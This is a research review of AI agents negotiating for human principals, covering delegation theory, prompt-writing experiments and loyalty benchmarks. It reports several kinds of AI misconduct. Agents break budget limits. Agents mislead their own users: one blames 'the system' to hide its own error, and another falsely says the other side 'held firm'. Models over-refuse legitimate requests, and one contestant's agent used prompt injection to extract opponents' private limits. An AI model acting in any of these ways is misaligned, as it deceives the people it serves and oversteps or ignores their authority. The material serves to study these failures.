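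These models fit an AI negotiator's provider better than the negotiator itself, because the provider wants to keep its customers and decides how to train the model. If customers judge negotiators by whether the deal looks right to them, the provider has a reason to produce a negotiator that panders to them. A customer who buys flour once a year and never learns what other contracts were on offer is in the position of Maskin and Tirole's uninformed public. She therefore has a reason to rely on tests done before she chooses a negotiator rather than on her own reaction to its deals.

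### Several principals with AI negotiators

Most of these models have one principal and one representative. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) instead studies several people who each leave a decision entirely to an AI agent that then interacts with the other agents. It distinguishes control (whether an agent does what its principal wants) from cooperation (whether the agents work well together). Either can fail because the parties want different things or because the agents aren't capable enough.

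Sourbut and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars that each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car scores 6 on the motorway and 2 on the beach road. If both cars take the same road, each loses 3 points on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Suppose the passengers' preferences match these scores exactly, so that control is perfect. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3. If one had taken the beach road, the average would have been 4. Sourbut and colleagues also prove that in some games with perfect control, the principals lose nearly everything they could have gained in the only stable outcome.

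Their main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall short of the best one available. The limit is the sum of four amounts:

- a loss from differences between each agent's preferences and its principal's;
- a loss from the agents' individual mistakes;
- a loss from their failure to cooperate;
- a remainder, which can arise when the agents' preferences give the parties different relative weights from the principals' own.

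Even if the agents are perfectly faithful, capable and cooperative, the theory guarantees only that no principal could do better without another doing worse. Every price between $40 and $100 meets that condition. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting whether the parties will reach a deal than who will gain more from it.

Sourbut and colleagues also tested the theory on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one factor at a time and held the others at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The principals did better as each factor rose, and alignment mattered more than capability. The researchers attributed this difference to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. The tests didn't use language models, so they support the mathematics but don't show how real negotiators behave. In a separate test, alignment was much easier to estimate than capability from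 a limited number of observations.

In that theory, the principals don't choose their agents in response to each other. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) treats this choice as a separate game between the principals. In its example, two parties use AI agents to bargain over a contract. Each chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one, and the second party can also add a tool that looks up market prices. Better models and the tool both increase the contract's value, but the tool also gives the second party a larger share of it.

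With the payoffs that Madmon and Tennenholtz assign, each party prefers the cheap model whatever the other does, and the second party always adds the tool. Both end up with 3.90. If both had chosen the expensive model without the tool, they would have got 3.91 and 4.23. A platform that banned the tool would raise the total from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party's payoff would fall slightly, from 3.90 to 3.85. Because the payoffs are invented, they show only that sensible individual choices can leave both principals worse off, not that they usually do.

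### Assumptions about preferences, bias and stability

The discretion model assumes that the owner knows how much she would lose from any discount in any state, but real principals often don't know this. The baker had never thought about a right to cancel, so she had no settled preference against which to measure her negotiator's bias. The models also simplify the bargaining. In the basic discretion model, the negotiator picks an action and nobody on the other side has to agree to it. *Delegated Contracting* (2025) comes closer to a real negotiation. In it, the principal limits the menus of contracts that her delegate may offer to a third party, who has private information and can walk away.

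The best cap depends on b, which the owner may not know. *Delegation and Discretion* (Armstrong, 1995) considers a principal who is unsure of her agent's tastes, and points out that limits on an untrustworthy agent also restrict a trustworthy one. Suppose half the available negotiators want exactly the discount the owner would want, and the other half want to give $40 too much. If the owner can't tell them apart, her best cap is 1 − 0.4/√2, or about $72, and her average loss is 0.044. If she learned her assigned negotiator's bias and adjusted the cap, her average loss would fall only to 0.037. If she could test the negotiators and pick an unbiased one, she could drop the cap and lose nothing. In this example, information about negotiators helps the owner much more in selecting one than in instructing one.

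Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, argue that it is unrealistic to assume an AI system's bias is known. They treat an agent's values and accuracy as uncertain and prove that a principal should leave every possible decision to it only under very strict conditions. She would have to agree with its preferences between all the options if she learned exactly what it believes and wants. For a particular kind of decision, she can accept a good deal of misalignment if the agent is sufficiently better informed, just as people use financial advisers whose fees they dislike. They add that an agent may face different problems from those its principal would have faced. For example, a negotiator may be able to write to two hundred buyers, while the owner would have answered one reply to her advertisement. She should compare the results of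 the two situations as well as the quality of the decisions.

He and colleagues offer a more cautious solution for a principal who knows only the largest bias her negotiator could have. They show that the random rule for that bias still gives her the best possible guarantee. Because the rule is designed for the worst case, it may be needlessly strict with a negotiator whose bias is small.

These calculations treat the bias as fixed during the talks. Hadfield and Koh doubt that economists can assume this of language models, and cite recent work questioning whether such models have stable preferences. If a new prompt or a message from the buyer raises the bias b from 0.1 to 0.4, the best cap falls from $90 to $60. Strategic delegation also depends on fixed preferences, because a buyer who can persuade a tough negotiator to soften has no reason to concede to it.

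The discretion models also assume that the negotiator stays within its cap. AI negotiators sometimes break price limits, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) lists accepting a deal that leaves the principal worse off than no deal as one way they can destroy value. A principal can enforce simple limits by having separate software check each deal before it becomes binding, as AP2 does for purchases. This works for a floor of $170, but not for an instruction to give a larger discount only when the buyer really needs one.

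## Experiments on instructions written for AI agents

The formal models assume that a negotiator stays within the limits its principal sets. An AI negotiator's limits are sentences in a prompt, and researchers can test their effect. Some experiments let many people write instructions for the same model and compare the resulting deals. Others give nearly the same instructions to many models.

### The car-sale experiment

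Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, asked people to write prompts for AI agents that would haggle over a used 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote one prompt for a buyer and one for a seller. The researchers asked for a "strategic playbook" that would still work if the numbers changed, and let people run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting.

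Participants earned a dollar for every $1,000 their agents gained, averaged over the two roles. If someone's seller got $20,500 for the car and their buyer paid $19,000, the gains were $2,500 and $3,000 and the bonus was $2.75. Participants earned nothing from a negotiation that ended without a deal. Everyone therefore had the same goal, whatever their personal tastes.

A separate group bargained over the same car themselves, in real time, each in one role and with one partner. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* reports that 299 people wrote prompts and 304 bargained themselves. It also reports that all the agents ran on one model and that the buyers' agents met the sellers' agents in a round-robin, with up to twelve rounds per negotiation. eLLMo sells simulated customers built from prompts, so it has a commercial interest in showing that prompts matter.

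Deals between agents were at least as spread out as deals between people, even though the agents shared a model. eLLMo reports 16.5% higher variance with agents, which makes the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, only about 8% larger. Imas's slides cautiously describe the human spread as similar if not smaller. So there is good evidence that delegation did not even out the results, but weaker evidence that it made them more unequal.

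The distribution of results changed more in shape than in spread when agents negotiated instead of people. According to eLLMo, about 35% of the deals between people split the $4,000 evenly, at a price of $20,000, but only about 14% of the agents' deals did. In a podcast interview, *Demand Collapse, Bargaining with Machines, and Behavioral AI Economics*, Imas says that people use norms such as splitting the difference, and that agents didn't unless prompted to. One participant, for example, told their agent to settle at 50/50 by the end, and it did. Many principals may never think to write down a norm they follow automatically in person, and if their agents ignore it, the deal won't reflect that norm.

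### Tracing a deal to whoever wrote the prompt

Because each buyer's agent met many sellers' agents, the researchers could separate the effect of a particular prompt from the luck of a particular negotiation. The usual method describes the seller's share of the surplus, when buyer *i* meets seller *j*, as

s<sub>ij</sub> = m + b<sub>i</sub> + c<sub>j</sub> + e<sub>ij</sub>

Here *m* is the overall average, b<sub>i</sub> is how much more or less sellers usually get from this buyer's agent, c<sub>j</sub> is how much more or less this seller's agent usually gets, and e<sub>ij</sub> is the remainder, which includes randomness in the model's replies and anything peculiar to the pair. If the remainder is small, anyone who knows which two people wrote the prompts can predict the deal well.

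eLLMo reports that the two people's identities accounted for about 73% of the variation. Bronevetsky (2026), in *Agentic Interactions*, a summary of a talk that Imas gave under that title, has the same figure. The slides add two others. Participants' measured characteristics explain about 16.9% of the variation, and embeddings of the prompts, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, explain 63%. These two figures must overlap, since they add up to more than 73%. That makes sense if people with different characteristics write different prompts.

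This effect is large, but the experiment held nearly everything else constant. In a real market, differences in cars, budgets and models would also explain some of the variation, so the prompts would explain less than 73%. That figure also combines the buyer's and seller's prompts. If both contributed equally, each principal's own prompt would explain only about 36% of the variation, and the other party's prompt would explain a similar share.

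The people in the human comparison each had only one partner, so the same calculation isn't possible for them. Skilled hagglers might influence a deal just as strongly when they bargain in person.

The 73% shouldn't be taken as a measure of authorship, because the experiment shows that a prompt can strongly affect a deal without the deal reflecting its writer's will. All the participants wanted as much of the $4,000 as possible, so when one person's agent regularly got $3,000 and another's got $1,000, the difference came from their prompts and not from what they wanted. The second person could have had a better deal by writing a different prompt, so they had influence over the terms, but they didn't decide on those terms and probably couldn't have explained them.

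Andrey Fradkin, one of the podcast's hosts and a co-author of *The Coasean Singularity*, doubts that the effect will last. He expects people's general assistants to pass bargaining to specialist systems, which would depend less on the user's wording. Imas agrees that designers could avoid the effect, and calls his result an existence proof. In Anthropic's Project Deal, participants' instructions seem to have made little difference to the results.

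### Who writes effective prompts

The agents' only information about the people they worked for came from the prompts. Even so, *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports that gender and personality substantially predicted the results. eLLMo and Bronevetsky both report that the gender gap reversed. In eLLMo's account, women did worse than men when selling the car in person, but agents with prompts by women did better as sellers than agents with prompts by men.

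The reversal must have come from the written instructions, since the agents had nothing else to go on, but it is unclear which features of the instructions were responsible. Perhaps some of the women wrote fuller instructions, or asked their agents to be firmer than they could have been in person without losing goodwill. To find out, researchers would have to change one feature of a prompt at a time. The finding also concerns only one task, and a gap that reversed when people wrote instructions instead of negotiating in person might reverse again with a different model.

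The researchers call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own objective *machine fluency*. They suggest it could become a new source of inequality, because two people with the same goal and the same software may get different deals. eLLMo attributes all the variation that measured characteristics don't explain, about 83%, to machine fluency. That can't be right if the writers' identities account for only 73% of the total, since the other 27% includes chance. If both percentages are shares of the same total, at most 56% of the variation is due to the writers but not explained by their measured characteristics. eLLMo also reports that people wrote better instructions for buyers than for sellers, which suggests that fluency is at least partly specific to the task.

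A related term, *specification hazard*, refers to the risk that an agent will follow an incomplete instruction towards an aim its principal doesn't share. Economists usually worry about moral hazard, where a worker has their own interests and hides a lack of effort. Pay can correct moral hazard, but an AI agent isn't paid, and the person who writes its prompt can't easily see the aims it acquired in training. eLLMo gives the example of a seller's agent told to get the best deal possible, which might take this as a reason to avoid conflict or to close quickly. The principal sees only a finished deal at a disappointing price.

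One possible remedy is practice runs, which let the principal see how the agent interprets an instruction before it matters. Participants in the car experiment could practice as much as they wanted, but their results still varied widely. They may not have practiced much, since only a few dollars were at stake.

Bronevetsky's summary contrasts "bad" prompts, which set strict limits such as a minimum or maximum price, with "good" ones, which describe a strategy and an overall goal in detail. This contrast is probably the researchers' advice rather than a finding against mandates. It seems to come from the good and bad examples that, according to the slides, participants saw before they wrote anything. The advice may itself have affected what they wrote.

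The advice is sensible for this task. A buyer's prompt that says only "never pay over $19,000" gives the agent no guidance on what to offer first or when to concede, and it fails if the next car is worth $30,000. If the seller's prompt sets a floor of $21,000, the agents can't reach a deal, although any price between $18,000 and $22,000 would have benefited both sides. But the participants had no private reason to refuse a price in that range. A bicycle owner who would rather keep her bicycle than sell it for less than $170 has a reason to refuse a lower price. A strict limit expresses that preference, which a description of strategy would leave out.

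### Warmth and dominance in a negotiation competition

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, studied the content of prompts, whereas Imas and colleagues looked mainly at who wrote them. They ran an international competition in which people designed negotiating agents by writing instructions for them. Their draft reports 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, gives a figure of more than 180,000 negotiations for the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

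Participants first practised on the sale of a used lamp, and then learned how their agents did in a sale of a used table that they hadn't known about. This let them see whether a prompt worked in general or only for lamps. After revising their prompts, they entered a final round with three negotiations:

- a buyer and a seller agree on the price of a chair;
- a landlord and a tenant agree on a rental contract;
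- a recruiter and a job candidate agree on terms of employment.

The chair is a *distributive* case, because the parties negotiate only the price. The other two are *integrative*, because both parties can gain by trading terms. Every agent negotiated with every other agent. The organisers scored agents on how much they got for themselves, how much the two sides gained together, how the other side felt about the negotiation, and how few turns they took.

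All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which the researchers chose partly because it followed prompts more faithfully than the alternatives they tried. They had a larger model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 on how much it emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs. One researcher checked a sample of these scores by hand. The analysis also covered dominance, which roughly means assertiveness.

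Agents with warm prompts reached deals more often in both kinds of negotiation, and in the integrative ones they earned more points for themselves. According to Walsh, many participants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. The warm agents' advantage came from reaching deals more often. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points than the cold agents, while dominant agents claimed more value.

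The value of warmth therefore depends on how much the principal loses when a negotiation fails. Suppose a warm negotiator sells the bicycle to 90% of buyers and gains the owner $30 each time, while a hard one sells to 60% and gains $40. With a single buyer, the warm negotiator gains $27 on average and the hard one $24. If a second buyer is waiting whenever the first sale fails, the averages become $29.70 and $33.60, and the hard negotiator is the better choice. The owner knows how many people have answered her advertisement, so she can usefully include that number in the prompt. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds a related caveat in Walsh's article that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it will put up with rudeness.

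The study doesn't prove that warm wording caused the extra deals. Participants chose their own wording, and those who asked for warmth may have written better prompts in other ways. The statistical model included only warmth and dominance, so it couldn't separate the effect of warmth from that of, say, careful planning. The overall winner had its agent reason through goals, possible concessions and the other side's priorities before each offer, which is standard advice for human negotiators.

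The competition's evidence on authorship is mixed. The agents seem to have adopted the manner their principals asked for, but some principals who asked for ruthlessness in order to win did worse because of it. A negotiator with the right to depart from its instructions might have softened when a deal was about to fail, as Burke's argument implies it should.

One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, putting instructions in its messages to try to make the opposing models reveal their private information. Developers have worked to make later models more resistant, so a success against GPT-4o-mini is weak evidence about current systems. But it does show why an instruction such as "never reveal my limit" may not be enough.

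### Limits that negotiators broke or misused

A price limit is the simplest kind of mandate and the easiest to check. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that ran *Choose Your Agent*, tested price limits in *The Automated but Risky Game*. Their agents bargained over 50 real products, drawn at random from a set of 100 electronic devices, vehicles and houses. The buyer's prompt contained a budget and instructions to get the lowest possible price and reject anything over the budget. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and had instructions not to sell below it.

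The researchers varied the budget in five steps. For a phone with a retail price of $1,000 and a wholesale cost of, say, $700, the steps would be as follows.

| Budget level | Buyer's limit | Prices that obey both sides' orders |
|---|---|---|
| High | $1,200 | $700 to $1,200 |
| Retail | $1,000 | $700 to $1,000 |
| Middle | $850 | $700 to $850 |
| Wholesale | $700 | $700 only |
| Low | $560 | None |

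At the lowest spending limit, any deal means that at least one agent has disobeyed its instructions. At the highest, the buyer's agent can pay $1,100 for a $1,000 phone and stay within its limit, although no sensible buyer would want it to.

Zhu and colleagues found both kinds of failure. Some buyers' agents spent more than their budgets, and some sellers' agents accepted less than the goods had cost. Other buyers' agents stayed within a generous budget but offered more than the retail price. Some negotiations repeated themselves until they reached the limit of thirty rounds. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives an example of the first kind of failure, in which an agent with $500 to spend on an iPhone agreed to pay $900.

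Most of the breaches seem to have come from the weaker models. eLLMo (2026) reports that the weakest shopping agents exceeded their budgets in more than 10% of deals, and that one did so in roughly 18.5% of cases where the budget was tight. These figures are second-hand and should carry less weight than the general pattern. A 10% rate would be unacceptable to anyone with a firm limit, though separate software could catch each of these deals before it became binding.

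A subtler failure was that agents with large budgets settled early. They had the same instruction as agents with smaller budgets, to get the lowest possible price, but they conceded more readily and got smaller discounts on the same goods. The spending limits explain part of the gap in discounts, since an agent that obeys an $850 limit will buy every phone at least 15% below the retail price, however badly it bargains. But they don't explain why agents with larger budgets conceded sooner. The budget apparently affected how hard the agent tried, although its principal had meant it only as a ceiling.

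The agent may bargain less hard if the principal gives it her real limit, but if she gives a lower one to make it bargain harder, it may refuse a price she would have paid. She could instead state a low target in the prompt and have the agent ask her about any price between that and her true limit.

The study covered nine models, and the choice of model made a large difference. The table shows each seller's total profit over the same set of products, as a multiple of GPT-3.5's.

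| Model | What Zhu and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| o3 | Strongest at moving the price, as buyer and as seller, but few deals |
| GPT-4.1 | Close behind o3 on price; highest total profit, 13.3 times GPT-3.5's |
| o4-mini | Close behind o3 on price; combined good margins with many deals |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Total profit 12 times GPT-3.5's |
| GPT-4o-mini | Highest profit per sale, but few deals |
| Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B) | Many deals with thin margins |
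| GPT-3.5 | Weakest in both roles; many deals with thin margins |

The ninth model was DeepSeek-V3. The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model against a GPT-3.5 seller moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while changing the seller's model against a GPT-3.5 buyer moved it by up to 14.9 points. Stanford HAI reports that buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2% more than they would have if the agents had been evenly matched, which comes to $20 on the phone but several thousand dollars on a house.

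Imas's slides, by contrast, report that better models made little difference to the car sale. The two results are compatible if the car experiment compared models that were already competent. Zhu and colleagues included GPT-3.5, from 2022, and found in a separate test of the Qwen2.5 family that larger models got better deals. Once a model can follow a prompt and keep track of the numbers, the quality of the prompt may matter more.

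All nine models are at least a year old and their developers have replaced them, so GPT-3.5's rate of overspending doesn't indicate how often a current model would overspend. The tendency to bargain less hard when there is money to spare may be more persistent, since a model could follow every explicit order and still have it. To measure this tendency today, one would have a current model buy the same goods under several budgets, all above the retail price, so that the budget itself couldn't constrain the discount.

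Another weakness is that the measurements relied on GPT-4o, which estimated the wholesale costs, extracted the latest price from each conversation and judged whether the buyer had accepted. If it mistook a polite reply for an acceptance, the record would show a breach that never happened. Such errors matter most for the budget figures, because the rates are only a few per cent and a few misjudged conversations could noticeably change them.

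### Rules, examples and broad goals

The instructions in all these experiments were ordinary sentences. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) varied the form of the instruction. Its main task was a die-roll game rather than a negotiation. Participants saw the result of a roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number, so they could cheat by misreporting it. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others had a machine do it.

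Those who delegated did it by writing rules for what the machine should report for each roll, choosing honest or dishonest past reports for it to learn from, or setting its goal on a scale from accuracy to profit.

About 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. Somewhat fewer were honest when they gave a machine rules for reporting, and fewer still when they gave it examples. When they set it a goal, fewer than one in six were honest. To cheat with a rule, a person has to write something like "if the die shows 2, report 6". With a goal, they can move a slider towards profit and leave the machine to infer that profit requires lying. The difference probably arises because people find it easier to ask for a dishonest result when they don't have to specify the dishonest act.

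In other experiments in the series, people wrote plain-language instructions for either a human or a language model. The models, from 2023 and 2024, carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than the human agents did. Explicit prohibitions tailored to the task reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it.

Reporting a die roll involves no other party who could react to the report or make a counteroffer, so the percentages can't carry over to bargaining, though the difference between the forms of instruction probably can. If an owner tells her negotiator, "Say that someone else has offered $190," when nobody has, she chose the lie herself. If she writes, "Get the most you can, I don't care how," and the negotiator invents the other buyer, she didn't decide to tell that lie and may never hear about it. But she could have ruled it out with one sentence, and she keeps the extra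 money.

By the earlier tests of authorship, she has little part in the false statement itself, but that does not mean she has little responsibility for it. Hobbes's rule that an author owns the wrongs she orders covers only explicit orders, and the experiments suggest that when people can choose a vaguer instruction, many will use it to get what they would not have ordered outright. The experiments recorded only what people asked for, so they do not show how responsible those people felt afterwards.

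### Assigned goals and real ones

In the car sale, the competition and the consumer-market study, the researchers assigned the principal's side its goals. Economists call these goals *induced values*. The Camry is imaginary, but the participant selling it wants a higher price because the bonus depends on it. Without assigned goals, the researchers could not have told whether a person whose agent accepted $19,000 had written a poor prompt or wanted a quick sale.

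The method leaves out what most real principals find hardest, working out what they want and putting it into words. Participants in the car experiment could copy the goal from their instructions, but the baker in the flour example had to work out her own, and she didn't notice that her lease mattered to her contract. An experiment with assigned values can measure how much of a known goal carries through from the prompt to the deal, but not how fully a person's prompt expresses what they want.

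In a study of this earlier step, which Imas describes in the podcast, he and Leo Bernstein first ask people to make their own choices, for example between money now and money later. They then ask the same people to program an agent that will actually choose for them from the same options. People give the agent what Imas calls aspirational preferences, which are generally more patient than those revealed by their own choices. The study was still running when he spoke, so the result is preliminary.

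If this holds up, a prompt may faithfully record a person's will and still lead to deals unlike any they would have made in person. A seller may write "hold out for a good price, I'm in no hurry" and mean it, yet take the first decent offer when a buyer is at the door. Schrage would give more weight to the instruction written in advance. But at the door, the seller may also have noticed that the buyer is pleasant, that the garage is full, and that she would rather be done with the sale.

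A better test of authorship would use goods that people own and want to sell. Each owner would rank possible deals, including some with unusual terms, and then write the agent's instructions without showing it the ranking. The researchers could compare the agent's deal with the owner's ranking, and ask her to rank the same deals again after the sale. A poor match with both rankings would point to a failure of the prompt or the model. If the deal matched the first ranking but not the second, the agent would have followed her original wishes, and she would have changed her mind since.

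## Experiments on negotiators who are watched or consulted

A principal who stays involved during a negotiation can make up for a poor prompt, but her involvement may also change how the negotiator behaves. Anticipatory representation depends on such a principal, because a representative can act on a forecast of approval only if somebody will review the result. Psychologists have studied these effects in human negotiators since the 1970s, and researchers have recently run similar experiments on AI.

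### Human negotiators who answer to constituents

In this research, a negotiator is accountable if they have to justify their conduct to constituents, who then evaluate and may reward them. Klimoski and Ash (1974), in *Accountability and Negotiator Behavior*, gave early evidence that accountability affects how a representative bargains. Later experiments examined when it leads to better or worse agreements.

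In *Looking Tough*, Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton (1979) compared negotiators whose constituents were watching with negotiators nobody watched. Both sides could gain by trading items they valued differently. The watched negotiators relied more on threats and other pressure, and the two sides gained less in total. To find a good trade, a negotiator usually has to admit that some items matter less than others, and a constituent who is watching may see that as weakness.

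Accountability can also improve a deal. Ben-Yoav and Pruitt (1984), in *Accountability to Constituents*, varied how accountable negotiators were and whether they expected to cooperate with the other side afterwards. Accountability raised the joint gains when negotiators expected to cooperate, but made them more contentious and lowered the joint gains when they didn't. A plausible reason is that negotiators who expected to cooperate needed a good result for their constituents but had to avoid antagonising the other side, so they had to look for terms that suited both.

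The effect of accountability also depends on what the constituents review. Simões (2011) reports in *Outcome and Process Accountability in Negotiation* that negotiators who answer only for the outcome tend to compete and miss joint gains, while answering for how they negotiated can raise those gains. In the flour example, the baker would hold her negotiator accountable for the outcome if she looked only at the price per kilo, and for the process if she asked which other offers it had explored.

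The effect of accountability also depends on whether people negotiate alone and whether they are under time pressure. O'Connor (1997), in *Groups and solos in context*, found that accountability made people more competitive when they negotiated alone. In teams, the members shared the pressure, and each felt little responsibility for the result. In *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation*, people played a game in which standing firm benefits a player if the other side gives way but leaves both sides much worse off if neither does. Time pressure made people less competitive when they negotiated only for themselves, but not when they answered to constituents.

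Aaldering, Zerres and Steinel (2020) found that a constituency's norms can encourage unethical bargaining through moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their usual standards don't apply. A representative may find a lie easier to excuse if it benefits the group.

### The same games with and without a user

Pan and colleagues tested whether a user's presence affects AI negotiators, in the framework that gives each user a private channel to their own agent. They ran each of seven games with each of eight models 100 times with no users and 100 times with a user on one side, for 11,200 runs in total. The same model negotiated for both sides, and another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user.

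On average, the side with the user did 13.7% better than it did without one, but the gains differed greatly between games.

| Game | What the sides negotiate | Change in payout with a user |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-Sell | Price of an item that costs the seller 40 and is worth 90 to the buyer | +35.8% |
| Ultimatum | Division of $100 | +25.9% |
| Service Contract | An engineer's hourly rate and length of contract | +19.2% |
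| Bike Sale | Price of a bicycle | +12.4% |
| Car Sale | Price of a used car | +1.4% |
| CaSiNo | Division of food, water and firewood between two campers | +1.0% (not significant) |
| Deal or No Deal | Division of books, hats and balls | −0.7% (not significant) |

Pan and colleagues expressed each payout as a share of the highest average payout in that game, then compared the shares, so these percentages are not relative increases. The result therefore depends on how they scored each game. In the car game, the seller's payout is the whole price, so if sellers averaged $12,000, a change of 1.4% would be about $170. In the service contract, both sides benefit only from rates between $100 and $105 an hour, so $1 an hour is a fifth of the amount they have to divide.

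The other side had no user in these runs, and the gains in the price games came out of its share, so those gains don't mean that both sides would do better if both had users. The camping game and the game with books, hats and balls allow trades that help both sides, but having a user made no significant difference in those games.

Agents with a user also bargained harder. Their opening offers were more aggressive on average, though not in every game. They made smaller concessions and held out longer, making 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9. They told the other side that a flexible preference was a fixed limit in 17.4% of runs, compared with 2.9% without a user. In one run, the user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent then told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable. This tactic was only weakly related to payouts.

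The results somewhat resemble those for watched human negotiators, who bargained harder without finding better trades. But Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton measured both sides' combined gains, while Pan and colleagues mainly measured one side's.

### Separating presence from information

The agent has all of the user's preferences in its prompt when the user is absent, but has to ask for them when the user is present. In one transcript of the camping game, the simulated user also tells the agent what opening offer to make, which item to concede first and what to keep private. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the user's presence from the effects of a different source of information and a second model's help with strategy.

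Some of the payout gain may come from having a second opinion. GPT-5.6 Terra gained 9.6% from consulting a copy of itself, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, gained the most from the user, at 19.0%. The gain also depended on which model played the user. In the division of $100, three agent models gained 24.9% on average when Terra played the user and 10.8% when Claude Sonnet 5 did, but Sonnet was the more helpful user in the bicycle sale.

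Pan and colleagues also ran the games with users who participated less. A passive user answered every question with a fixed message such as "I'll leave it to you". An opening-only user briefed the agent normally, then became passive. The table also gives the share of runs with misconduct. Misconduct here means making misleading statements, creating false urgency or, when dealing with the other side, introducing terms outside the game.

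| User | What the agent knows about preferences | Change in payout | Misconduct towards user | Misconduct towards other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | All of them, from the prompt | – | – | 2.6% |
| Passive | Only what its role implies | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Opening-only | What the user says in the briefing | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Fully involved | What the user says in the briefing and later | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

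Payouts depended on what the user said. A passive user produced no gain, and a briefing produced about half the gain that a fully involved user did. Misconduct depended less on the user's advice. Agents with a passive user misled that user 60% as often as agents with a fully involved user did, and their misconduct towards the other side increased by more than a third as much.

However, the passive condition removes information as well as conversation. An agent that asks what its user wants and is told only "I'll leave it to you" may invent things because it has so little information. Surprisingly, its payouts were about as high as those of an agent that had the preferences in its prompt, perhaps because a seller's agent doesn't need to be told that a higher price is better.

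Pan and colleagues addressed part of this objection in extra runs with four of the models, in which they gave the preferences directly to agents that also had a fully involved user. Payouts rose by 24.2%, almost the same as the 24.0% gain in the comparable runs where agents had to ask. Misconduct towards the other side was 7.8%, compared with 1.1% when there was no user. So neither effect came from having to ask for the preferences. Completely isolating the effect of the user's presence would have required a passive user and an agent that already knew the preferences, a combination they didn't test.

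### What agents told their users

Some of the 14.3% figure comes from the agent having a user to report to, and so another person it could mislead. The rate varied between models, from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Without Haiku, the average falls to about 9%. In most cases, the agent gave a false report of the talks or left out an important alternative.

The most common problem in how agents treated the other side was inaccurate statements about the negotiation, such as overstating how much an offer had improved. This looks more like carelessness than deceit. Longer negotiations give agents more chances to make such mistakes, and Pan and colleagues estimate that length explains about a third of the increase.

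A model, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified the misconduct. The researchers chose it after comparing several models' labels for 20 negotiations with one author's. It agreed with the author fairly well but made errors, which matter when the misconduct rates are only 2.6% and 5.5%.

Two of the published transcripts show how far a right of consent protects a user. In one, the other side offered the user two hats and wanted to keep the books and the ball. The agent told its user that the deal included both hats and the ball, and the user approved. The agent's private notes show that it then noticed its mistake, but instead of admitting it, the agent told the user that "the system" was asking for approval of a different deal. The software had attached the exact terms to the request for consent, so the user saw that the deal did not include the ball and refused.

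In the other transcript, the user wanted to give the other side as little of the $100 as possible. The user told the agent to offer $42, and to pay $43 only if the other side refused. The agent accepted $43 without offering $42, then reported that the other side had "held firm". The user consented to terms that were accurately reported this time, but couldn't know that the agent had never tried the better offer. By the earlier tests of authorship, the user could refuse the deal but not change it, even though they had told the agent to try for a better one.

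When the researchers removed the consent step in the extra runs, misconduct towards the user fell from 13.4% to 4.3%, and payouts hardly changed. The drop in misconduct is partly because the agent has one fewer occasion to describe the deal to its user. Letting users read the agents' full conversation didn't reduce misconduct (13.9%), though an attentive user could still discover from it that nobody had offered $42.

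### Testing loyalty under pressure

The service contract, car and bicycle games are adapted from PrincipalBench, a test of loyalty by Li and Shi (2026) in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* It has 75 scenarios in which an agent acts for a principal while talking to someone whose interests may conflict with the principal's. The principal stays involved and can send further requests. Li works for Pine AI, which offers agents that negotiate bills and handle complaints by phone, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

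Li and Shi distinguish six ways an agent can fail its principal. In the bicycle sale, they might look like this:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Leakage | The agent tells the buyer that the owner would take $170 |
| Capitulation | It accepts $160 because the buyer threatens to leave |
| Posture | It says that the owner is keen to sell, without naming a figure |
| Authoring | It puts her lowest price in the advertisement |
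| Moderation | It reveals the name of another bidder, who had asked for privacy |
| Over-refusal | It refuses to summarise the owner's own notes for her |

The test covered thirteen models. Nine failed in under 20% of runs, one in 46%, and three (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B) in 54% to 75%. The three worst mostly failed by refusing legitimate requests, which they did in 67% of runs. They leaked information in 3% of runs, so a test that counted only leaks would have made them look like the most loyal models.

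Li and Shi deliberately included many legitimate requests among the scenarios behind these figures, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often a model would fail in ordinary use. The gap between the two groups of models persisted in a more balanced set of new scenarios, which makes it more credible. In all the scenarios, a model rather than a person played the other side.

Li and Shi also wrote a prompt with seven rules for loyal behaviour. One rule is to treat the other party as a stranger whose claims of urgency are negotiating tactics. Another is to keep public offers inside the principal's private limit, because an offer at the limit reveals it. The rules cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25% to 12% in one set of runs, but they made the over-refusing models worse.

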